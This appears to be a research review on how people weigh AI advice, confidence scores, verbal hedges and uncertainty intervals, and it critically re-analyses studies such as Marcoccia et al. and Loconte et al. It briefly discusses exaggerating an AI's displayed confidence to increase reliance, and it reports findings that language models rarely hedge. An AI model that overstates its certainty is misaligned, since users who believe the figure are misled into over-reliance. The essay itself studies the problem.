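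All the participants then practised with the same AI, which was 94% accurate, but only one group saw it express cautious probabilities. In a final test without the AI, that group gave near-certain answers less than 40% of the time and was better calibrated than before, while the other groups' calibration hardly changed. That group's accuracy did not improve significantly more than the others', so its better calibration came mostly from people becoming less sure of themselves.

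### The loss of "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how having an AI's answer available affects this choice. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got the questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always leave the answer blank or write that they didn't know.

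In the first four experiments, participants with access to the AI chose whether to consult it. In the last, the AI's answer appeared automatically. The table shows how often people declined to answer. "Paid" participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and gained or lost nothing if they declined.

| Experiment | Unpaid, no AI | Unpaid, AI | Paid, no AI | Paid, AI |
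|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the unpaid conditions, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Extra guesses alone can't explain this drop. In the third experiment, unpaid participants without the AI attempted 68% of the questions and got 28% of all the questions right, while those with the AI attempted 98% and got only 11% right. Some people must have given up answers that they knew or would have guessed correctly.

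Confidence also rose with the AI. In the second experiment, the only one to measure it, average confidence in the unpaid groups was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Participants rated their confidence after every question, including those they declined to answer, which lowers the first figure. But even if those without the AI had rated every declined question at zero, their average for the questions they attempted would have been only about 36.

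### What payment changed

Payment made people more careful with the AI. When participants could choose whether to consult it, those who were paid did so for fewer questions (4.5 out of six, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, in the third experiment). Among people with access to the AI, accuracy rose with payment from 10% to 17% in the second experiment, from 11% to 16% in the third and from 7% to 14% in the fourth. Payment also made them answer "I don't know" more often in the last two experiments, though far less often than people without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would increase these answers less when the AI was available, but the data did not support this.

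Under this payment rule, answering pays only when the chance of being right is better than even. In the third experiment, paid participants with the AI got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, losing an average of about 36 cents over six questions. Those without it got 27% right and 32% wrong, and would have lost about 3 cents. The unpaid participants had no such reason to decline to answer, since they lost no money by guessing wrong. With the AI, they almost never answered "I don't know", which could mean that they believed it or only that it gave them an answer to type.

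### What almost always wrong advice can show

When an AI gives good advice, following it is sensible, so it's hard to tell deference from good judgement. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore chose questions that the AI would get wrong. This let them show that people stop saying "I don't know" even when the AI's answer is no use to them. They argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know that the AI was almost always wrong, and someone who expects an AI to be right about most film questions has good reason to take its answer.

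The questions also contributed to the fall in accuracy. The same behaviour would have raised accuracy if the AI had usually been right. Three stronger models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried, including GPT-5.5, failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. No one has tested whether people give up answering "I don't know" as often with an AI that is usually right.

The experiments compared having AI advice with having no advice. No group received the same wrong answers from another person or a search engine, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to AI advice and how much would occur with a ready-made answer from any source.

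## Confidence scores shown by the AI

Two recent experiments seem to give opposite answers about how people respond to the confidence an AI displays. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that people tended to follow confident advice even when it was wrong and to ignore hesitant advice even when it was right. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) concluded that people deviated more from an AI's judgments when it was more confident. Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers measured people's responses.

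### High, medium and low labels on logic puzzles

Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants chose an answer, saw a mock-up AI's answer and could then change their own. A short Italian phrase described the AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The researchers avoided percentages because people disagree about what they mean, and some earlier studies had treated 75% as high confidence while others treated it as medium. The AI was right on only half of the puzzles, but people working alone in a pilot study got about 26% right.

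On eight puzzles the AI's confidence label was accurate, in that the AI was either highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after the advice (95% interval 18 to 23). On the seven puzzles with misleading labels, accuracy rose by only two points (0 to 4). The other five puzzles had the medium label.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated" and the misleading ones "miscalibrated", but a single answer can't be calibrated in the usual sense, since even a perfectly calibrated AI makes some confident errors. The researchers varied something closer to discrimination from puzzle to puzzle. Over the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label matched the answer eight times and misled seven times, so it was almost useless. Someone who knew this would have ignored the labels and taken most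 of the AI's answers, since the AI was right about twice as often as people.

The table shows how often participants made two kinds of mistake. Each figure is the odds of the mistake divided by the odds of the better response, so a value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the better response.

| AI's confidence | Gave up a correct answer after wrong advice | Kept a wrong answer after correct advice |
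|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

The effect was much larger for correct advice than for incorrect advice. When the AI's advice was correct but shown with low confidence, most people who had the wrong answer kept it.

Fregosi and colleagues report that high confidence made people more likely to follow wrong advice, and that miscalibration did too. These are the same result, because every wrong answer with a high label counts as miscalibrated, and the figure is 0.46 for both. They also suggest that people may have sensed when a label didn't fit, because participants rated advice with a matching label as slightly more useful than advice with a misleading one (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But the ratings depended much more on whether the label was high (2.48) or low (1.87), and the matching and misleading sets may have contained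 different shares of high labels, which could explain the difference.

Every participant saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so the puzzles with matching labels may have been ones where people were easier to help regardless of the label. People gave up correct answers less often after the medium label than after the low label. This would be odd if only the label mattered, so it gives some reason to suspect that the puzzles also mattered. Randomly assigning labels to puzzles for each participant would remove the problem.

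Misleading labels would probably have done more harm in an easier task. Wrong advice can only mislead people who start with the right answer, and only perhaps a quarter of people did on these puzzles.

### A lie detector with random confidence

Loconte and colleagues asked people to judge whether short written accounts of surgery, car accidents and missed work deadlines were truthful. Each participant read ten accounts. A mock-up AI lie detector showed its verdict beside each account on a slider from certain lie to certain truth. Participants answered on an identical slider, which started at the midpoint. On a scale from 0 (certain lie) to 100 (certain truth), the AI might score an account it judged a lie at 45 when it was "indecisive" and at 5 when it was "very confident".

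One group's AI was right 54% of the time and the other's 89%, and participants knew their AI's accuracy. The researchers excluded 120 people, nearly all for failing attention checks, and analyzed data from the remaining 373.

The main measure was the participant's score minus the AI's. When the 54% AI made an indecisive accusation, participants scored the statement six points more truthful than the AI did, and the gap grew to 40 points when the accusation was very confident. With the 89% AI, the gap grew from eight points to 26. When the AI very confidently judged a statement truthful, participants' scores were below the AI's, by 23 points with the worse AI and 15 with the better one. Loconte and colleagues had predicted that people would stay closer to an accurate AI when it was confident, and they interpret the opposite result as an aversion to highly confident advice, especially accusations.

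The researchers also measured how well the scores separated truths from lies, using the AUROC for truths versus lies (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen truthful statement gets a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie. The better AI had an AUC of 0.90 on its own, but participants who saw its verdicts reached only 0.76. With the worse AI, participants reached 0.57, which was not reliably better than the AI's own 0.54.

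Participants therefore made the good AI's verdicts worse. Loconte and colleagues argue that participants must have reversed many of its classifications, but the AUC can't show this, because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on which side of the midpoint they fall. If every participant had moved every AI score halfway towards 60, the statements would have stayed in the same order and the AUC would still have been 0.90. The drop shows that participants changed the order. They may have added opinions of their own that were mostly noise, or some may have used the slider differently from others.

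### How participants rated themselves against the AI

After the task, participants compared their own performance with the AI's on a ten-point scale, where higher scores favoured the participant. The average was 6.5 with the 54% AI and 6.0 with the 89% AI. They rated the average human slightly higher, at 6.7 and 6.1 respectively. Even participants who knew their AI was right 89% of the time thought on average that they were at least as good, although research has repeatedly found that people detect lies at about chance level.

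Loconte and colleagues offer this overestimation as one explanation for the deviations. People who rated themselves higher relative to the AI deviated further from its scores, but the correlation was modest (0.34). Participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated themselves highly because they had just overruled the AI ten times.

Their other explanation draws on truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. A confident accusation without reasons may not overcome that assumption, and people may also hesitate because a false accusation harms the person accused. However, accusations had no consequences in the experiment, and participants were paid the same however they judged, so it didn't directly test whether fear of harming someone makes people hesitate.

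### Distance from the AI's score and weight given to it

Both explanations assume that people resisted the AI more when it was confident, but a growing distance between their answers and the AI's doesn't establish this. Suppose a person would score a statement 60 without advice and always moves halfway to the AI's score. When the AI gives 45, they answer 52.5, 7.5 points away. When it gives 5, they answer 32.5, 27.5 points away. The distance more than triples, even though they give the AI the same weight, 0.5, both times.

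In general, the distance is

distance = (1 − weight) × (unaided answer − AI's score)

so it grows whenever the AI's score moves further from what the person would have said, even if the weight stays constant.

The same person would also seem to resist accusations more than other verdicts. If the AI gives 95, they answer 77.5, which is 17.5 points away. If it gives 5, their answer is 27.5 points away. They started slightly on the trusting side, so a confident accusation is further from their initial view than a confident verdict of "truthful". Truth-default theory may well explain why people start there, but this asymmetry can arise without any extra reluctance to accept accusations.

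Loconte and colleagues report the average distance between the AI's scores and participants' answers at every level of confidence. They don't report participants' average answers, but these can be approximated by adding the distance to the middle of each range of AI scores.

| AI's verdict | AI's score | Average answer with the 54% AI | Average answer with the 89% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, very confident | 5 | 45 | 31 |
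| Lie, confident | 16 | 43 | 41 |
| Lie, moderately confident | 26 | 47 | 40 |
| Lie, poorly confident | 36 | 51 | 47 |
| Lie, indecisive | 45 | 51 | 53 |
| Truth, indecisive | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Truth, poorly confident | 65 | 65 | 69 |
| Truth, moderately confident | 75 | 64 | 71 |
| Truth, confident | 85 | 72 | 76 |
| Truth, very confident | 95 | 72 | 80 |

With both AIs, answers moved towards the AI's verdict as its confidence rose. The average answer was 53, just on the truthful side, after an indecisive accusation from the better AI, and 31 after a very confident one. For both AIs, the published medians also imply that more than half of the answers given after a very confident accusation agreed with it.

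Between the most confident "lie" and the most confident "truth", the AI's score rises by 90 points. Average answers rose by about 28 points with the 54% AI and 49 with the 89% AI, which implies weights of roughly 0.31 and 0.54. In both groups, the answers at these two extremes fit a simple model in which people would have answered about 62 without advice and gave the AI a constant weight. At the levels in between, the model is off by up to about six points. It accounts for most of the growth in the distance between people's answers and the AI's score, and for the smaller distances with the better AI, which people sensibly gave more weight.

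Loconte and colleagues also analysed the size of the distance, ignoring its direction. It grew with the AI's confidence when the AI judged a statement to be a lie, but did not change reliably when the AI judged a statement truthful. So even by this measure, people showed no general aversion to confident advice.

### What would settle the question

The weight may not have been constant, because the averages could combine people who copied the AI with people who ignored it, in proportions that changed with the AI's confidence. Participants also gave no unaided answers, so the figure of 62 is only an inference.

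The decisive test would compare how much weight participants give the AI's advice at each confidence level, using scores they gave before and after seeing its verdict. If people are averse to confidence, that weight should fall as the AI's confidence rises. The existing public data allow a weaker test of whether participants' answers level off as the AI's score approaches 0 or 100. The average answers level off somewhat with the 54% AI but hardly at all with the 89% AI.

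A constant weight could still be a mistake, because advice from a calibrated AI deserves more weight when the AI is confident. If a person who is 60% sure of an answer multiplies their odds by the AI's, they should move to about 55% when the AI gives 45%, and to about 7% when it gives 5%. That leaves them ten points from the AI in the first case and two in the second. Someone who always moves halfway ends up at 32.5% in the second case, which is much too unsure. In a two-way choice, however, moving halfway always picks the same answer as multiplying the odds, since both methods favor the answer of whoever is more confident.

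The lie detector wasn't calibrated, though. Loconte and colleagues assigned its confidence at random, so the better AI was right about 89% of the time whether it was indecisive or very confident. Participants had almost no ability of their own to detect lies, so they would have done best to ignore the confidence and score every statement near 11 or 89, depending on the AI's verdict. They couldn't have known this, because they weren't told during the task how often confident verdicts were right.

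### Why people give AI scores too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how much weight professional radiologists gave to an AI's predictions. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance. The radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the scan, even though the two partly overlapped.

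*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found a similar pattern when the AI gave a recommendation with no precise probability. People moved their beliefs in the direction of the advice but kept some weight on their own first assessment, even though AI is often more accurate than people. They seemed to give the AI more weight the more accurate they believed it to be.

People can give an AI's advice too little weight because they overrate themselves or because they underrate the AI. Suppose a person has good reason to be 60% sure that a photograph is real, and a calibrated AI puts the chance at 25%. Combining the two should give about 33%. If the person wrongly feels 80% sure, they end up at 57%. If they feel 60% sure but treat the AI's 25% as if it were 40%, they end up at 50%. To correct the first error, they need to learn how accurate they are themselves, while the second requires learning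 how accurate the AI is.

In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues separated these causes and found that people's overconfidence in their own information mattered more than their distrust of the AI. This fits the first of Loconte and colleagues' explanations. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best policy would let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and send the uncertain ones to people along with its prediction. Once the AI handled the confident cases, showing people its predictions on the rest added almost nothing.

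A more questionable remedy is to exaggerate the AI's confidence. Fregosi and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people sometimes did better with an AI that appeared more confident than it should have been. This may be because people give the AI's advice too little weight. Suppose a person is 70% sure that a photograph is real, a calibrated AI puts the chance at 20%, and the person gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.3. Their combined estimate is 55%, so they answer "real", although the odds favour "fake". If the AI had displayed 2% instead, the combined estimate would have been just below 50%, and they would have answered "fake". But exaggeration would also give the AI's mistakes more influence, and it would mislead anyone who believed the displayed number.

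### When a confidence score improves decisions

A confidence score can help people if it is good enough. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a class or a borrower was a good credit risk. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction and its uncertainty. People who saw the uncertainty made more accurate decisions than those who saw only the prediction, and their own confidence was better calibrated.

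The uncertainty information in that experiment was unusually good. Marusich and colleagues checked it against the correct answers before showing it to anyone, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. The score penalises confident errors heavily: a probability of 90% scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't. The researchers note that developers couldn't use their method in practice because they wouldn't know the correct answers in advance.

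In Li and Steyvers's experiment with falling dots, final accuracy rose as the AI's confidence better distinguished its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Accuracy was 67% when the AI's confidence was uninformative, 69% with an AUROC of 0.76 and 73% with an AUROC of 0.89. These figures suggest that a confidence score with an AUROC typical of language models might add only a few percentage points.

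Even an informative confidence score is of little use if people can't do better than the AI when it is unsure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people were more likely to accept recommendations with high confidence scores than those with low scores. The scores did not improve their decisions, because people also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence.

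*Why not both?* (2025) describes an experiment designed to separate what people find hard from what an AI finds hard. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, rated their confidence, saw a real model's prediction and then answered again. (There were 120 participants according to the abstract and 112 according to the methods section.) The researchers chose cases on which the model was right 75% of the time. A quarter were easy for both people and the model, a quarter were hard for both, and the rest were easy for one and hard for the other. A case counted as easy for the model if its confidence was at least 80%, and hard if its confidence was below 65%.

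One group saw only the model's prediction, and a second also saw its probability. A third group saw both, along with how often the model correctly identified high and low earners, and a fourth saw all of this plus an explanation. In three of the four groups, accuracy clearly improved on the cases where people were unsure and the model was confident. The model's advice made virtually no difference when people were sure and the model was not.

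One of those three groups never saw a confidence figure, so its improvement probably came from being open to advice on cases where the model was usually right. A confidence display may therefore be credited with a benefit that people would have had without it. There was some sign that the figure helped, since the group that saw only predictions was the only one whose final accuracy did not reliably exceed the model's 75%. But the two groups with the most information were already more accurate than the others before they saw any advice.

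After each case, participants also rated how much they had relied on the model. Their ratings were 13% lower when they were confident themselves, but only 5% higher when the model was confident. Most of that increase came from the group that saw only the probability, whose ratings were 19% higher for confident predictions. In the groups that also saw the model's record or an explanation, the model's confidence made almost no difference to the ratings.

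### Displays that make decisions worse

An earlier experiment from 2023 suggests that showing confidence can do harm when the AI performs poorly. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 135 people to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories. Each participant worked with one of three classifiers: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. For each picture, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice, and then learned the correct answer.

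With the best classifier, showing the AI's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% (95% interval 2% to 28%). With the worst, it lowered them by 23% (10% to 36%), and with the middle one it had no clear effect. Showing confidence also raised the odds that people changed their answers by 56% and 41% with the two weaker classifiers, and lowered them by 30% with the best one.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that calibration is the reason. The least accurate classifier's confidence was also the furthest from its real accuracy, so its confidence scores may have misled people. They acknowledge that they can't separate this from the effect of low accuracy, because their less accurate classifiers were also less well calibrated.

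The display without confidence scores showed only the AI's top choice, highlighted in green, while the display with them showed all 16 categories in shades of green, including the AI's second and third choices. Some participants may have switched to an alternative they would not otherwise have considered, which would count as a change of answer even if it wasn't the AI's main advice. Showing only the top choice with its confidence score would test the effect of confidence more cleanly.

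Confidence scores can also make people agree with each other more without making them more accurate. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists agreed with each other more when they had AI help on cases where the AI was confident. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, rose from 0.73 to 0.81. On low-confidence cases it hardly changed (0.52 and 0.53). The greater agreement is an improvement if the confident predictions were right, but if some were wrong, several pathologists may have made the same mistake, and a second opinion would be less likely to catch it.

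The certainty an AI displays may also influence how sure people feel about their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people's average confidence in their decisions was about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. They were only about 0.1 points more confident when the advice was correct than when it was wrong.

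### Learning to correct a misleading score

People who use the same AI repeatedly may learn how well its confidence scores predict whether it is right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told if it was. The colours were in fact equally common, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

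The AI was right half the time, but different groups saw different patterns of confidence. The overconfident AI typically displayed around 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, so participants had to learn to doubt anything below about 75%. With the reversed AI, high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong. The table shows how often participants correctly judged whether the AI was right.

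| AI's confidence | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence about as well as they learned to use the standard scores. Reversed scores were much harder to learn to use. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants who saw them were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

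Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model in which c is the confidence on the screen and v is the participant's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers the estimate at every level of confidence, and w is how strongly the person responds to differences in confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every confidence score at face value.

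At the start, participants had an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69. With these values, a person reads a displayed 10% as 29%, 50% as 65% and 90% as 89%, so they trust the AI more than its low scores warrant and react too little to differences between scores. By the end, participants with the overconfident AI had become much more sceptical overall, with a b of −1.9, and much more sensitive to the displayed score, with a w of about 2.8. They now read 50% as 13%, 70% as 62% and 90% as 99%.

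People who failed with the reversed AI ended with a w of almost exactly zero, while successful learners reached about −2.2. Those who failed had stopped using the scores but hadn't learned to interpret them in reverse. A similar model could test Loconte and colleagues' conclusion. If people moved away from a verdict as the AI's confidence rose, w would be negative, but the average answers to the lie detector imply that it was positive with both AIs.

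Learning would probably be slower outside the laboratory. The AI's scores separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99, and participants found out within moments whether the AI was right. Real users may wait months to find out, or never find out. Participants also couldn't form a useful opinion of their own, which let them concentrate on the scores but left them only the feedback to check the scores against.

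A score's name may matter less than how the score behaves. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), people saw the same numbers labeled either as specific measures of an explanation's quality or as a generic "AI confidence". Their accuracy and over-reliance were nearly the same either way. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, a 2022 experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin found that an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy people had observed from the AI more strongly affected whether they accepted those answers.

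## Uncertainty expressed in words or inferred by the user

An AI can also express doubt in words, which leaves readers to judge how much doubt the words convey. Suppose two people are each 60% sure that a photograph is real, and an AI tells them, "I'm not sure, but it seems to be fake." One takes this to mean a 55% chance that the photograph is fake, and the other takes it to mean 80%. If each goes with the more confident judgment, their own or the AI's, the first stays with "real" and the second switches to "fake".

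People also differ in how they interpret numbers, but a researcher can check whether a number is calibrated. To check a phrase such as "I'm not sure", the researcher must first decide how often answers that begin with it should be right.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. The AI answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose questions so that four answers were right and four wrong. One group saw answers that began with a plain "Yes" or "No". In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or from a general perspective ("It's not clear, but it seems"). A fourth group had no AI, and everyone could search the web.

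| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Final answer correct | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

The group with first-person hedges differed reliably from the group without hedges on all three measures. General hedges had effects in the same direction, but small enough to be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the perspective of the hedge matters, but the two groups with hedges did not differ significantly from each other on any measure.

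Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group gives a different result. People who saw general hedges agreed with 85% of the unhedged answers and 71% of the hedged ones. For first-person hedges, the drop was smaller, from 80% to 73%, and could be due to chance. General hedges may therefore have reduced agreement with the answers they introduced more than first-person hedges did.

First-person hedges may instead have made people warier of the AI as a whole. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group got the question right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the general group and the group that never saw a hedge. The first-person group was also the least willing to use the system again. But each person saw only about two wrong answers without a hedge, so this explanation needs a larger test.

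Oba and Berger's research on advice between people, which Kim and colleagues cite, might have suggested the opposite result. It found that "I feel like" was more persuasive than "It feels like". Kim and colleagues suggest that the first person strengthens whatever message it is used in, which would make a tentative recommendation more persuasive and a warning more worrying.

The hedges were useful in this experiment mainly because the AI was so unreliable. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. General hedges raised people's accuracy from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 95% to 83% when the AI was right. First-person hedges raised accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when it was right. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right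 80% of the time, randomly placed general hedges would lower their accuracy by about six percentage points, and first-person hedges by about one.

Hedges also prompted some checking. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. In the general group, they spent 2.2 minutes on questions with hedged answers and 1.8 minutes on the others. The group that never saw a hedge searched for 19% of the questions, which suggests that hedges added checking, but the evidence is weak because the groups' overall search rates did not differ reliably. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, by contrast, the only change was that people checked less when the AI was confident.

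At the end of the study, Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why the AI expressed uncertainty. Most (102) thought it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting sources. A few thought it was trying to seem more human, protect its credibility or avoid liability. Someone who interprets a hedge as modesty or legal caution has little reason to doubt the answer that follows.

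### How language models use hedges

Hedges can help people decide which answers to doubt only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. More recent research gives little reason to expect this of language models. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how language models communicate risk, describes a 2025 study in which Ulmer and colleagues found that models hedged little because they prioritized helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Another 2025 study it describes found that models were considerably inconsistent in the words they used to hedge, although additional training improved the calibration of their hedges. A third found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

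If a model rarely hedges, the absence of a hedge is weak evidence that an answer is right, so readers who treat every unhedged answer as confident will over-rely on the model. Kim and colleagues tested only people in the United States, in English, but *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports over-reliance in other languages too.

### Uncertainty from chance and from missing knowledge

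In Kim and colleagues' study, participants who saw "I'm not sure" were more likely to attribute the AI's uncertainty to its own limitations than those who saw the general hedge "It's not clear" (21% against 7%). They were less likely to attribute it to conflicting information or a hard question (41% against 52%).

Researchers distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, or from factors missing from the data. For example, two houses with the same floor space and number of bedrooms may sell for different prices because different buyers happened to bid. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the AI has learned, as when a model trained mostly on rural homes prices a luxury flat in a city. Data on more sales would reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

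The distinction should affect how people use advice. If the AI gives a wide range because prices vary by chance, the same variation affects a person's own estimate, so the wide range is no reason to prefer that estimate to the AI's. If the range is wide because the AI has seen few similar flats, a person who knows the city may well do better.

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people act on this difference. In their first experiment, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a simulated AI's estimate as a range, and could then revise their own. The uncertainty varied from 3% to 90% either side of the midpoint. One group was told this was "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and the other that it was "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Participants had to pass a test on what their term meant before continuing.

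People relied less on the AI when its range was wider. The published regression implies that people whose first estimate lay outside the range gave the midpoint a weight of about 0.86 when the range was narrowest. With the widest range, the weight fell to about 0.57 for data uncertainty and 0.42 for knowledge uncertainty. Holstein and colleagues conclude that the weight fell more steeply for knowledge uncertainty, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a large difference.

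People whose first estimate was inside the range moved only about 30% of the way to the midpoint, however wide the range was. Wider ranges contain more first estimates, which is another reason they reduce average reliance.

In the second experiment, another 80 people estimated 16 prices each. One group saw only the overall range, while the other also saw a level for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was 0.48 in the first group and 0.45 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the two levels seemed more likely to reject advice completely when either was high.

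The two kinds of uncertainty again had similar effects. For people whose first estimate was outside the range, raising the level from "very low" to "very high" reduced the weight they gave the advice by 0.27 for data uncertainty and 0.24 for knowledge uncertainty. This small difference is the reverse of the one in the first experiment, which is another reason to doubt that people particularly distrust an AI that lacks knowledge. When both levels were "very high", people ignored the advice entirely in at least half of the answers.

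Treating both kinds of uncertainty alike may have been reasonable in this task. In the first experiment, the midpoint of the simulated AI's range missed the true price by three quarters of the stated uncertainty, whatever the uncertainty was called, so wider ranges meant worse advice in both groups. Participants also saw only four facts about each house (bedrooms, bathrooms, living space and local income), so they had little chance to supply information the AI lacked. A task in which people have such information would better test whether they can use the distinction.

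### Whether admitting uncertainty costs influence

Advisers may hide their doubts because they expect confident advice to be more persuasive. Some research supports this expectation, since people often assume that a confident person knows more. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested it in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Most of the studies were about upcoming sports games, one was about deaths from COVID-19, and one about the preferences of other survey respondents.

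Participants made a prediction and then saw an adviser's. In ten studies the adviser was a statistical model, and in two it was supposedly a person. When predicting the total points in an American football game, for example, some participants saw only the model's best guess, such as 45. Others saw the same guess with a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In most studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's for a possible bonus.

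In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval showing its uncertainty, and the difference was statistically reliable in seven of those. The effect was small. In the largest study, participants chose the model's prediction 33.1% of the time with an interval and 30.4% without one. In the study of preferences, the figures were 41% and 35%.

Part of the explanation may be that people can tell from an interval when their own guess is implausible. In the study of preferences, people whose guess lay outside the adviser's 95% interval chose the adviser's prediction 46% of the time if they saw the interval and 36% if they didn't. Among those whose guess lay inside it, the figures were 28% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the COVID-19 study, seeing the interval raised the weight of advice from 0.49 to 0.56 for people outside it and lowered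 it from 0.43 to 0.37 for people inside it, and both changes were reliable. Holstein and colleagues' participants also revised their first estimate less when it was inside the AI's range.

People may also find advice more credible when it includes an interval. In the study of preferences, people rated the adviser's predictions as more accurate when they saw an interval (about 5.7 versus 5.4 on a nine-point scale). Their average rating of their own predictions hardly changed, which is somewhat surprising if the interval worked mainly by showing people that their own guesses were bad, because most people's guesses fell outside it.

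These results are compatible with Holstein and colleagues' finding that wider ranges reduce reliance, because that study compared wide ranges with narrow ones, while Gaertig and Simmons compared a range with no range. Gaertig and Simmons did find that 75% and 95% intervals were equally persuasive, even though the 95% intervals were wider. But a 95% interval is wider because it has to contain the truth more often, not because the adviser is less sure, so the two intervals expressed about the same uncertainty at different confidence levels.

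It is hard to say why intervals increased influence while Kim and colleagues' hedges reduced it. One possible reason is that an interval, unlike "I'm not sure", shows which answers are unlikely. Another is that the questions were about different topics. Nobody can know the score of a game that hasn't started, so an adviser who admits uncertainty about it may seem realistic. A factual medical question already has an answer, so a hedge may suggest that the adviser doesn't know it. Testing both hedges and intervals on the same questions could separate these explanations.

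Intervals can also make bad advice more persuasive. In one baseball study, the adviser's predictions were random numbers, and participants would have done better with their own. They chose the adviser's prediction 35% of the time when it came with an interval and 31% when it didn't.

### Confidence inferred from speed and ease

An AI often gives only an answer, with no number, range or hedge, but people may still form an impression of how sure it is. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on these impressions. In the first, 113 people practised finding a faint striped pattern in one of two noisy images. They then watched another agent do the same task and rated from 0 to 100 how confident it had been in each choice. The researchers presented the agent as another person in half of the trials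 and as a robot in the other half, but they generated both agents' choices and response times in the same way, using data from earlier human participants.

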